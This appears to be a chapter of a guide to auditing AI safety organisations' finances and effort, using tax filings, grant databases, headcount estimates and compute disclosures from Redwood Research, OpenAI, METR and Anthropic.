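Schedule I names US organizations that received more than $5,000 in grants, with the amount and purpose of each grant. OpenAI's nonprofit listed 22 grants for 2024:

| Stated purpose | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment research | 14 | $4,927,000 |
| Other AI safety work | 2 | $1,333,333 |
| Education, farming, economic opportunity and other purposes | 6 | $1,350,000 |
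| Total | 22 | $7,610,333 |

Grants for Superalignment, OpenAI's programme on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, made up 65 percent of the money. Including the other two safety grants raises the safety share to 82 percent. This figure covers only one nonprofit's grants and excludes the research and products of OpenAI's companies, so it can't show how OpenAI as a whole divides its effort.

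A grant can include assets as well as cash. Siviq's grant table shows $250,000 from Redwood to Constellation in 2024, but the underlying data also includes $429,955 of leasehold improvements (building work on a rented office). Together they equal the $679,955 in Part IX.

Schedule L covers loans, grants and business dealings with insiders. Neither Redwood nor OpenAI reported any for 2024. Yet Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* describes Redwood's board chair as the chief executive of Constellation, which received Redwood's grant that year. Redwood's answer may well be correct, because the questions concern grants to insiders or to entities in which they hold at least 35 percent control, and running a charity doesn't by itself give someone that much control. An auditor interested in conflicts of interest should compare the boards and staff of grantor and recipient by hand.

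Schedule R lists related organizations, which are defined mostly by legal control. In its 2023 return, Redwood reported pay from a related organization, evidently Constellation. For 2024 it reported no related organizations, so its pay table shows $0 for Thomas and Bregan, though both still held posts at Redwood and Constellation. According to LucidoData, Constellation paid Thomas $274,975 and Bregan $249,664 that year.

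OpenAI's Schedule R lists 13 related entities, including a holding company in California and subsidiaries in Ireland, Japan and the UK. It gives no income or assets for any of them, and OpenAI explains that the nonprofit received no share of the companies' profits or losses for 2024. An auditor can use the schedule to find other filings but still needs to read them.

Schedule O contains written explanations of answers given elsewhere in the form. It is worth reading in full because it's short and often has the only explanation of an unusual number.

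### Why Redwood's revenue almost disappeared

Redwood's revenue fell from $10,036,347 in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. A 2026 newsletter article, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, presents this as a sign that funding for independent safety research is fragile, and refers to donors who stopped giving. It acknowledges that a grant cycle may have ended, but doesn't mention Constellation. It also describes the fall in assets from $12 million to $6.5 million as happening over two years, when all of it happened during 2024.

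Four years of figures give a calmer picture:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Revenue less expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,904,248 | $2,341,569 | $11,562,679 | $11,562,679 |
| 2022 | $12,049,894 | $12,759,191 | −$709,297 | $10,853,382 |
| 2023 | $10,036,347 | $12,590,834 | −$2,554,487 | $8,298,895 |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2,922,498 | −$2,900,438 | $6,497,522 |

In 2021 Redwood received almost six times what it spent, and it drew on the surplus afterwards. At the end of 2024 it had $6.1 million in cash and savings, enough to cover about two years and eight months of spending at the 2024 rate, excluding the grant to Constellation.

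Accounting rules often cause jumps like this. A US nonprofit that uses accrual accounting, as Redwood does, generally records an unconditional grant in full when the funder promises it, even if the money arrives over several years. Suppose a funder promises $9 million in December 2023 for work from 2024 to 2026. The nonprofit records all $9 million as revenue in 2023 and none in the next three years. If it spends $3 million a year, it reports a large surplus followed by three deficits, even though the funder and the nonprofit are both following their plan.

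The balance sheet in Part X lists grant instalments that funders have promised but not yet paid as "pledges and grants receivable". Redwood had only $75,586 of these at the start of 2024, so most of its earlier grants had already arrived as cash. Funders may have meant that money to last several years, or they may have decided not to renew, but the return doesn't show which.

Constellation's spin-off also explains some of the fall in Redwood's revenue. The 2023 grant list of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, includes $5.3 million for Redwood's general support and a separate $3 million for Constellation's co-working space. Open Philanthropy then described Constellation as a project of Redwood. It later made grants to Constellation directly, including the $3.2 million in *Constellation General Support*. LucidoData puts Constellation's revenue at $12.6 million in 2024, up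 from $6 million the year before. If that is right, the two organizations together raised more in 2024 than Redwood had in 2023, and most of the revenue missing from Redwood's accounts had moved to Constellation.

### How much of the fall in expenses was the spin-off

Redwood's expenses fell by $9,668,336 between 2023 and 2024. The 2024 return gives both years' totals for three broad types:

| Type | 2023 | 2024 | Fall |
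|---|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | $5,097,655 | $679,955 | $4,417,700 |
| Salaries and benefits | $3,709,667 | $842,174 | $2,867,493 |
| Other expenses | $3,783,512 | $1,400,369 | $2,383,143 |
| Total | $12,590,834 | $2,922,498 | $9,668,336 |

The largest fall was in grants, and Constellation's first return shows why. According to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, Redwood transferred a $4,341,360 grant that a funder had restricted to Constellation's use, along with other assets. Constellation's contributions for 2023 totaled $4,895,655. GrantExec lists two Redwood grants that year totaling $5,095,655, the smaller of which was about $200,000. If the smaller grant was exactly $200,000, the larger one equals Constellation's total contributions. So Redwood almost certainly recorded the whole transfer as a grant, and therefore as an expense, although it was mainly moving part of itself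 into a new legal entity.

Excluding transfers to Constellation in both years, Redwood's expenses fell 71 percent, from $7,695,179 to $2,242,543. The transfers account for $4,215,700, or about 44 percent, of the unadjusted fall.

The spin-off also explains part of the remaining $5.5 million, because Redwood was still paying to run Constellation for much of 2023. Constellation reported 13 employees and expenses of $2,812,000 for its first period, so those costs were substantial. But Redwood's research team was also shrinking, as the departures in Part VII show. The programme expenses in Part III of the 2023 return are the best place to find the split between office and research spending. Without that split, an auditor can report that Redwood's own activity fell, but can't say by what percentage its research fell.

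Combining the two bodies avoids part of the problem. For 2023, the auditor adds their expenses and subtracts the transfer, so that the same money doesn't count once when Redwood hands it over and again when Constellation spends it:

Combined expenses = $12,590,834 + $2,812,000 − $4,895,655 = $10,507,179

That is 18 percent less than Redwood's $12,759,191 in 2022, when it still ran both activities. Extending the series to 2024 requires Constellation's expenses from its own return, because the $0 LucidoData lists is clearly a gap in the data.

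### Checking that net assets add up

Net assets are what an organization owns minus what it owes. Part XI explains how they changed during the year, and the calculation should close exactly:

Closing net assets = opening net assets + revenue − expenses + other changes

For 2024, Redwood reported opening net assets of $8,298,895, revenue of $22,060 and expenses of $2,922,498, which would leave closing net assets of $5,398,457. It reported closing net assets of $6,497,522. Part XI lists the $1,099,065 difference under "other changes in net assets", and Schedule O explains it only as a "Book/tax GAAP adjustment". GAAP, or generally accepted accounting principles, is the standard set of US accounting rules.

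The figures add up, but the explanation is almost useless because it implies that Redwood treated something differently in its books than in its tax return, without identifying what. The amount equals 38 percent of the year's expenses, which is large enough to matter. It is also unusual for Redwood, whose revenue and expenses accounted for the whole change in net assets in 2022 and 2023.

On Redwood's balance sheet, "other assets" fell from $5,962,614 to $426,334 during 2024, and "other liabilities" fell from $3,666,713 to zero. The remaining $426,334 was a balance between Redwood and Constellation. Removing an office lease or other Constellation items from the books could produce an adjustment of this sort, but that is a guess. Redwood's accounts for the year had no outside audit or review, so there is no independent accountant's report to consult. An auditor can ask Redwood about the adjustment,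 then check that its 2025 return opens with $6,497,522.

Redwood spent $2.9 million more than it received in 2024, but its net assets fell by only $1.8 million. Estimating the deficit from the change in net assets would therefore understate it by more than a third.

OpenAI's reconciliation has no such gap. Opening net assets of $21,132,340 minus a deficit of $7,084,037 equal the reported $14,048,303. In Part XII, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit was part of a consolidated independent audit for 2023. For 2024, it reported no audit, only a compilation or review by an independent accountant, both of which involve much less checking than an audit.

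### UK company and charity accounts

UK filings omit some of the information in a Form 990 but include a few details it lacks. A British alignment nonprofit is usually a registered charity, a limited company, or both. If it is both, it files with Companies House and the charity regulator.

In England and Wales, charities above a small income threshold send their accounts and a trustees' annual report to the Charity Commission within ten months of the year end. The report describes the year's activities and often the plans for the next one, which gives the auditor a dated statement of priorities to compare with the spending. The accounts also show restricted funds, which donors gave for a particular purpose. Larger charities usually list each fund's income and spending. Form 990 gives only a total for assets with donor restrictions, so a British charity's accounts can be better evidence that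 it spent a grant on the work the funder intended.

UK charity accounts show less about pay than US tax filings do. A charity must disclose what it paid its trustees, who are usually volunteers. For other staff, it reports how many earned more than £60,000, in bands of £10,000, without naming them. The chief scientist of a British equivalent of Redwood Research would appear only as one person in a band. The accounts also have no standard list of the highest-paid contractors, which makes computing costs harder to find.

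When a small company's public filing lacks a profit and loss account, an auditor can often estimate the result from two consecutive balance sheets. If accumulated profits fall from £400,000 to minus £200,000 and the company paid no dividends, it lost about £600,000. New share capital on the same page shows how much investors put in. The notes must also give the average number of employees, which the auditor can use to check the company's staff page.

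The UK register also has records of some American organizations' subsidiaries. OpenAI's Schedule R lists OpenAI UK Ltd, whose accounts cover only that subsidiary. A subsidiary often charges its parent for staff and other costs plus a small margin. Its revenue may therefore come from the parent rather than from customers, and its steady profit may show nothing about how the group is doing.

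## Tracing money through grant databases

The public tax returns of US nonprofits usually omit donors' names, so an auditor can try to identify donors by matching funders' published grant lists to the recipient's revenue. This helps test claims about independence, such as a promise to take no money from AI companies. It can also show which work funders chose to pay for.

### What each source lists

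Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Entries in its grant databases normally give the recipient, amount, date and area of work. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the databases contain "the vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months of the award. It withholds a few grants whose publication could endanger grantees or make their work much less effective, and sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant first. Some entries combine several similar grants. Until mid-2025 it also wrote a short summary of the work behind most grants. Grantees sometimes reviewed these summaries before publication, as Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* explains, so the summaries aren't fully independent.

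The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises funders, mainly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. Each row of its grants table gives the funding round, the source of the money, the organization, the amount, the receiving charity and the purpose. The receiving charity column is especially useful because it often lists a fiscal sponsor.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists recommendations, which can differ from payments. Its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) warns that some grants might not happen and that others might appear later. The announcement includes $460,000 for PIBBSS, a research fellowship, but SFF's full table has no PIBBSS row for that round. The table also lists $116,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, but the announcement shows that the centre had already been awarded $315,000 as a "speculation grant", an advance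 made before the round ended. Under SFF's rules, a larger advance replaces the recommendation, so the table understates the intended grant by $199,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes many small grants. It is part of EA Funds, whose database lists the fund, grantee, payout and a project summary for each grant, according to *EA Funds has a public grants database*. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Fifty-two grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked that their grants not be reported publicly.

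EA Funds lets grantees opt out of public reports, though an established organization that asks for privacy may be slightly less likely to get a grant. If EA Funds is uncomfortable making a grant privately, it may ask to forward the application to private donors or other large funders, according to *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. A grant made this way may not appear in any public list.

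Manifund, an online funding platform, posts project proposals and the amounts raised. SFF's table lists Manifund's receiving charity as Manifold for Charity, a name an auditor may need when searching tax filings.

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, list their grants on Form 990-PF. Public charities that make grants file the ordinary Form 990, so a search of 990-PF returns misses them. Granted AI's *Alignment Research Center*, which uses 990-PF filings, lists $1.5 million from one funder to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* lists three grants to ARC totaling almost $4.6 million and notes four more.

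Governments publish registers too. USAspending.gov lists the recipient, agency, amount and dates of US federal awards. These records can overlap with private funders' lists. For example, the US National Science Foundation's AI safety programme is a partnership with Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

### From a list of grants to a match

The auditor starts by collecting every name and sponsor the recipient has used. In late 2023, SFF recommended $345,000 for the "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program" and $97,000 for "MATS London Ltd", both through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $732,631 for the same training programme through another charity, AI Safety Support. A search for only "MATS Research", the programme's current name, would miss all three grants, which total almost $1.2 million.

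The next step is to remove duplicate listings. In 2023, SFF's table listed $3,247,000 for ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, with Tallinn as the only source. But the announcement of that round also listed the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, as a funder. FLI's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) lists $1,401,000 for the same team, and Cause IQ lists $1,846,000 from the charity Founders Pledge. These two amounts add up to exactly $3,247,000, so the Founders Pledge grant was probably Tallinn's part, paid through an intermediary. Adding all three listings would give $6,494,000, twice the real amount.

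Funders also give to other funders. SFF recommended $692,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund in late 2023, so adding the two funds' totals would count some money twice.

The auditor then separates the date of an award from the date of payment. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down about $34.3 million of recommendations. Only $6.15 million had been paid, another $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which recipients get only if they raise money elsewhere, and most of the rest was awaiting payment. Amounts can also change after an award. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* (2024) gives June 2024 as the award date of a $1,680,000 grant but notes that the amount was updated in August. Accounting rules complicate the dates further, because a recipient may book a grant as revenue when the funder promises it.

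After classifying each grant by its stated purpose, the auditor adds up the grants from one accounting year and compares the total with the revenue of the legal entity that received them.

### METR's 2024 revenue

METR began inside ARC as ARC Evals, according to EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. A grant search should include both names, the legal name Model Evaluation and Threat Research, Inc., and Project Canary, METR's joint project with the research institute RAND.

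ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR had revenue of $13,639,155 in 2024 and expenses of $8,234,524. Public records identify only about a third of the revenue:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Transfer from ARC | $4,553,935 |
| SFF's 2024 recommendation | $204,000 |
| Contributions not matched to a listed amount | $8,845,100 |
| Total contributions | $13,603,035 |
| Investment income | $36,120 |
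| Total revenue | $13,639,155 |

Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* lists the transfer as ARC's only grant, with the purpose "program spin-off". It dates the grant to 2025 and wrongly gives the source as a Form 990-PF, although it also describes ARC as a public charity. Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* makes the same mistake about the form but dates the grant to 2024, the year ARC's assets halved to $3.7 million.

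METR's accounts support the earlier date. Its net assets at the end of 2024 were $5,404,631, equal to its surplus for the year. The simplest explanation is that METR started the year with no net assets and booked the transfer as revenue.

The SFF match is less certain, because METR may have received or booked the $204,000 in 2025. SFF's later recommendations, which were $120,000 plus a matching pledge of $428,000 in 2025 and $775,000 plus a pledge of $1,426,000 in 2026, came too late to explain the 2024 revenue.

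Much of the unmatched $8.8 million probably came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR announced the award on 9 October in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). It said it would use the money to develop tests of whether AI systems can act autonomously, and to help companies and governments run them. However large the full award was, it can account for at most about $9 million of the 2024 revenue, even if the SFF grant arrived later.

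On its about page, METR thanks many other donors, including the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and several named individuals. The page gives no amounts or dates, and some of these donors may have first given after 2024. An auditor could look for METR's legal name in the foundations' 2024 returns, and in their 2025 returns in case a foundation paid after METR booked the revenue.

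### How the separation from ARC distorts the figures

Most of METR's $5.4 million surplus in 2024 was money that ARC already had and transferred to it, so the surplus overstates how well METR's fundraising went that year. Without the transfer, METR's revenue would have been $9,085,220, only $850,696 more than it spent.

ARC's 2023 revenue of $10,043,597 includes earlier grants to the evaluation team, among them the $3,247,000 from Tallinn and FLI and probably the $220,000, mainly for staff costs, that *Longtermism Fund August 2023 Grants Report* (2023) records. ARC may have passed on part of this money in the transfer, in which case counting both the original grants and the transfer as METR's funding would count the same dollars twice.

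METR's 2024 expenses are also incomplete. Its return shows that a related organization, presumably ARC, paid six of its listed staff a total of $457,601 that year. Four of them, including METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, each got 30 to 33 percent of their pay from the related organization and the rest from METR. That share is close to four months' salary, so METR probably took over their pay in the spring. Its expenses could rise in 2025 only because it paid its staff for a full year.

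A combined series for ARC and METR is more useful:

| Year | Bodies included | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ARC, with its evaluation team | $4.5 million | $1.4 million |
| 2023 | ARC, with its evaluation team | $10.0 million | $6.3 million |
| 2024 | ARC and METR, minus the transfer | About $14.3 million | About $13 million |

The 2022 figures come from Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center*. Granted AI lists ARC's 2024 revenue as $5.2 million. ARC's assets fell by about $3.7 million that year, which implies expenses of roughly $9 million if its debts changed little. An auditor should replace that estimate with the figure in ARC's return.

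ARC's revenue fell by almost half in 2024, while METR's appeared to rise from nothing to $13.6 million. But together the two organizations raised about 40 percent more than ARC had in 2023.

### What a grant's purpose shows

A restricted grant pays for particular work, so its stated purpose shows what the funder wanted. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI AI Alignment Research Projects 2024* (2024) records $2.4 million for research expenses on several alignment projects mentored by the researcher Ethan Perez. Good Ventures lists the same grant on its own site, so an auditor could count this one twice too. If FAR.AI produced no research from those projects, an auditor would have good reason to ask what happened to the money.

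A general support grant lets the recipient choose what to work on. Open Philanthropy's description of the Palisade grant mentions research on hacking, deception and persuasion, but this is a summary of Palisade's work and doesn't restrict the money to those topics. Nearly all SFF grants are also for general support. When SFF funds a named project inside a larger charity, the grant's stated purpose identifies the project but not which work within it has priority.

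Epoch AI has received both kinds of grant. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists donations of at least $70,000, among them three grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026:

| Month | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
| July | $600,000 | Computing |
| October | $22,732,096 | General support |

The March grant shows that Coefficient Giving wanted to fund the tracker. The October grant was more than eight times as large, but an auditor can learn little from it about which of Epoch's projects either organization considered most important. An auditor should keep general support in a separate category rather than divide it among topics, because a funder's description of the recipient isn't evidence of how much money went to each one.

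A restricted grant may not increase an organization's spending on the work it funds. Suppose a group planned to spend $1 million of its own money on interpretability, then received a $1 million grant for that work. It could move its own money to policy and still honour the grant. A group with no unrestricted money couldn't do this, so auditors should look at the recipient's reserves before drawing conclusions about its priorities.

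### Money the databases miss

Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets the donor recommend grants. The charity reports the payment on its return but doesn't name the donor who recommended it. Some wealthy donors also publish their own grant databases. Inside Philanthropy argues that even good ones deserve "an asterisk" when the donors give through private companies and donor-advised funds instead of foundations. Auditors then have no 990-PF to help them check that the list is complete.

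Gifts from individuals are often harder to trace. METR's *Why donate?* recommends the donation site every.org for most gifts, so a donor's money may pass through an intermediary before it reaches METR. Some public tax returns show the amounts of large gifts without the donors' names. An auditor could match an unusual figure, such as $1,846,000, to a grant in another list.

Paid work for AI companies rarely appears in grant databases, and the companies generally don't have to publish the contracts. On Form 990, fees for services normally count as programme service revenue. METR reported none in 2024, which supports its statement that it doesn't take payment for its risk assessments. METR also states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but readers can't confirm this from the return, because a donation from an AI company would be included in contributions without the donor being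 publicly named.

METR's free access to AI companies' models may be valuable, but Form 990 generally excludes donated services from revenue, so the figures may not include it. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It reported no fees for 2024, so the income from that contract probably came later.

An auditor can use the same line of the return to partly check FAR.AI's 10 percent cap on revenue from AI developers. If all its service fees came to 6 percent of revenue, they could not have broken the cap by themselves, but donations from unnamed AI developers could have pushed the total over it.

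### Checking funders against paper acknowledgments

Researchers often thank their funders at the end of a paper, so acknowledgments let a reader check funding without relying on what funders publish. In the conference count, the compilers found Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgments of 120 AI safety papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and FLI in eight. This supports the impression from grant lists that Open Philanthropy was a leading funder of safety research.

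The numbers don't measure dollars, however. A paper may thank one funder for a small travel grant and another for several years of salary in the same words, and one grant may lead to many papers. SFF has recommended millions of dollars for alignment groups, yet no philanthropic funder except Open Philanthropy appeared in more than ten papers. One likely reason is that SFF mostly gives general support to organizations, whose researchers may not thank every donor in each paper. The count also leaves out METR's web reports, policy work and any funder not on the compilers' list.

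For a single organization, the funders' names are more useful than the totals. If three of a nonprofit's papers list a foundation in their acknowledgments that is missing from the auditor's grant list, the foundation may have made an unpublished grant or funded a co-author at another institution. The wording of the acknowledgments sometimes shows which. The auditor should search for both Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, because papers published after the funder changed its name may use either name.

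## Estimating headcount and compute

Grants mostly pay for researchers and the computers that run their experiments. If an organization calls a topic its first priority, it should have people and computers assigned to it. An outsider can sometimes check for this long before the tax return appears, but the people and computers are hard to count.

### Where staff numbers come from

| Source | Whom it counts | Common errors |
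|---|---|---|
| Staff page and archived copies | Everyone the organization chose to list on that date | Includes fellows and advisers; may omit contractors |
| Professional profiles, mainly on LinkedIn | People who name the organization as their employer | Some never update a profile after leaving; others have none |
| Author lists | People who worked on released papers | Includes interns and outside co-authors; misses support staff and unpublished work |
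| Filings | Employees of the reporting entity, the legal body that the filing covers | Usually no breakdown by research topic |
| Company answers to surveys | Whoever the company decides to count | The company may decline to answer |
| Press counts | Whoever the journalist decides to count | The method may be unpublished |

For a nonprofit, the staff page is usually the best starting point. The auditor should save it on the same dates as the careers page and compare names as well as totals. The total may be 20 in both years even though eight interpretability researchers left and eight policy analysts joined.

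Filings use several definitions of headcount. On Form 990, a charity reports everyone who was on its payroll at any point in the calendar year, so a charity with ten posts that replaced four people would report 14. A British company in the same position would report an average of about ten. A stock-market prospectus normally gives the number of employees on a particular day.

Surveys can collect information that no filing contains, but the companies control the answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) sent AI companies a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, which grades them on safety. In the section on whistleblowing, a company could choose "Prefer not to answer" and skip the remaining questions. Anthropic answered partly by referring to its transparency website. An auditor who uses a survey to count safety staff should record the exact question with each answer and treat a refusal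 as missing data.

Two incomplete lists can help to estimate how many people are missing from both. Suppose an auditor finds 40 members of a company's safety team through papers and 50 through professional profiles, with 25 people on both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap:

Estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

Here that gives 40 × 50 / 25 = 80 people. The two lists contain 65 different names, so about 15 people are probably missing. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Researchers who publish probably keep public profiles more often than engineers who don't publish, in which case the real total is above 80.

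### Contractors, fellows and mixed duties

A staff page counts a visiting fellow and a permanent researcher as one person each. Full-time equivalents give a better idea of capacity because they add up the fraction of a full-time year that each person works.

A hypothetical nonprofit lists 24 people on its staff page. Fourteen are full-time employees, four are fellows who stay for three months, three are contractors who work one day a week, and three are unpaid advisers who do almost no work. The full-time equivalent for the year is 14 + (4 × 0.25) + (3 × 0.2), or 15.6. A reader could honestly report a headcount of 14, 15.6, 21 or 24, depending on whom the count includes and whether it adjusts for time worked.

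Mixed duties are a bigger problem at AI companies. An engineer might spend three days a week making a model more useful and two days testing whether it deceives users. Counting only full-time safety staff leaves that engineer out, while counting everyone who does some safety work treats the engineer's whole salary as safety spending. Estimating how much of the engineer's time goes to safety requires inside knowledge, so an outsider should publish a low count of people who clearly work on safety full-time and a high count that adds the doubtful cases.

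### Olson's count of 373 safety staff

Olson (2026) counted safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and called the count "a rough estimate". According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent, worked full-time on safety.

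Mentat describes the counting method as undisclosed and notes that the count has no definition of "safety". Readers can't tell whether Olson included policy staff, people who work against misuse, or red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In her column, she refers to "safety-oriented roles", which could include people other than full-time safety researchers.

The average also hides large differences between the companies. Mentat mentions reports of two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI. If Olson used the same numbers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had only about 170 between them.

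In an organization with 11,000 employees, adding 110 people to the safety count raises its share by one percentage point. Except for Olson's figures, the numbers in the table below are invented to show how much the share depends on the definition of safety staff.

| Who counts as safety staff | Safety staff | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers only, if they are half of Olson's 373 | 187 | 11,000 employees | 1.7% |
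| Olson's count | 373 | 11,000 employees | 3.4% |
| Plus 1,000 researchers who spend a fifth of their time on safety | 573 | 11,000 employees | 5.2% |
| Plus 450 people in policy and work against misuse, but no part-timers | 823 | 11,000 employees | 7.5% |
| Olson's count, compared with technical staff only | 373 | 6,000 technical employees | 6.2% |

All five shares are low, so Olson's broader point that these companies assign few people to safety would hold under most of these choices. But a difference in definition alone could explain a change from 3.4 to 5.2 percent between two articles.

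The total number of employees also changes quickly. In February, Olson (2026) reported in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* on the company's size in early 2026. By 30 September it employed about 5,300 people, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by thezvi, which cites page 228 of the company's prospectus. If Olson's March total included 2,000 people at Anthropic, replacing that number with 5,300 would raise the total to 14,300 and lower the safety share to 2.6 percent. This probably understates the share, because Anthropic is likely to have hired safety staff during those months too.

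Former employees sometimes disclose staffing figures. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Outsiders can't reproduce the fraction without a list of the original team, but they can at least judge whether it is plausible by looking for departures in archived staff pages, profiles and the affiliations on later papers.

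### Why compute can matter more than headcount

Experimental alignment research often requires training large models or running them repeatedly. Twenty researchers who want to test a training method on a company's best model can do little if they have to wait months for chips, and hiring ten more would make the wait longer. A theory group mostly needs people's time, so a low compute figure is not evidence that it is being neglected.

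Compute can be a major cost even for a small nonprofit. Redwood Research's payments to two cloud companies in 2024 equalled 56 percent of its spending on salaries and benefits. The contractor list in Form 990 gives a rough idea of an experimental group's compute costs, but it omits smaller suppliers and any compute the group received for free.

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Rivals could use that information to guess how much a company is investing in its next model, and accounting rules don't generally require companies to report spending on safety experiments separately. Work that makes a model both safer and more useful is also as hard to classify when estimating compute as when counting papers.

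Outside estimates can help establish a developer's total compute, but they don't separate safety experiments from other research and development. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) use for research and development and for inference (running finished models). The compute developers use can differ from what they own because some mainly rent their chips. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI tentatively estimated that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

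### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. The company disbanded the team in May 2024. Later that month, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the commitment, citing about six unnamed people familiar with the team. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that the team's compute never came close to 20 percent.

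In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This restatement covers more kinds of work than the original commitment and omits "secured to date". The post does not include a figure for how much compute the Superalignment team had received.

Even the original promise has more than one meaning. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 identical chips in July 2023 and later tripled that number to 300,000. The promise could have meant any of these amounts:

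| Reading of the pledge | Chips in use for alignment | Share once the total has tripled |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's use of the 2023 chips, spread evenly over four years | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, for the whole four years | 20,000 | 6.7% |
| A fifth of all chips, including later purchases | 60,000 | 20% |

On the smallest reading, OpenAI had to give alignment work 20 / 4 = 5 percent of the 2023 stock each year. Once the stock had tripled, that was 5 / 3, or about 1.7 percent of the total. The largest reading requires 12 times as many chips, but the phrase "secured to date" seems to rule it out. "Secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.

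The reported shortfall therefore doesn't prove a breach under every reading of the pledge. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the compute near the end of the period, which runs until July 2027, though the refused requests and the disbanding of the team after ten months make this hard to believe. An auditor can fairly report that several people said OpenAI failed to keep the pledge, and that OpenAI has given outsiders too little information to check its restated commitment.

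A pledge like this would be much easier to test if it specified the number of chip-hours per year, the type of chip, and which work counts.

### Anthropic's figure of 6 percent

Anthropic published a breakdown of its research compute in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. During the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. For research driven by AI systems, the share was about 12 percent.

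Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work. It also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. A company could therefore assign a quarter of its researchers to safety and still report that safety uses less than 10% of its compute.

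Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Splitting that compute evenly between the two categories would have raised the safety share, but an outsider can't calculate by how much without knowing how much compute was involved.

The two percentages also limit how much of the research AI systems could have driven that week. If the 12 percent is the safety share of the AI-driven part of the same compute, that part can't have been more than half of the total, because 12 percent of half the compute is already 6 percent of the total. If AI systems drove a quarter of the compute, the safety share of the other three quarters was about 4 percent.

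One week is a small sample. A big training run that began on 14 July could have lowered the safety share even if the safety teams used as many chips as before. The figure also leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research and development took 60 percent of Anthropic's total compute, for example, safety would have received 3.6 percent. The 6 percent therefore can't be compared directly with OpenAI's pledge, which referred to all the compute the company had secured by 2023.

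Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor measures such as these. Until they publish a check, the 6 percent figure is only self-reported. Later editions will be more useful if they cover randomly chosen weeks or a whole quarter, with the same rules throughout.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more detailed disclosure. Each company would log every computing job with its chip-hours and other details, sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and publish the totals. Companies would have to convert hours on different chips to a common unit, since a new chip can do much more work in an hour than an old one. Dean and Larsen argue that companies could cheat the basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. An error of 6 percentage points would be tolerable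 for checking a large cut in capabilities work, but it is as large as Anthropic's entire safety share.

Estimates also depend on how an auditor defines capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Both rules make sense for a scheme that aims to slow AI progress by restricting compute. But an auditor who used them to check whether a company supports alignment theory could overlook a productive team almost entirely.

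### Reading a prospectus

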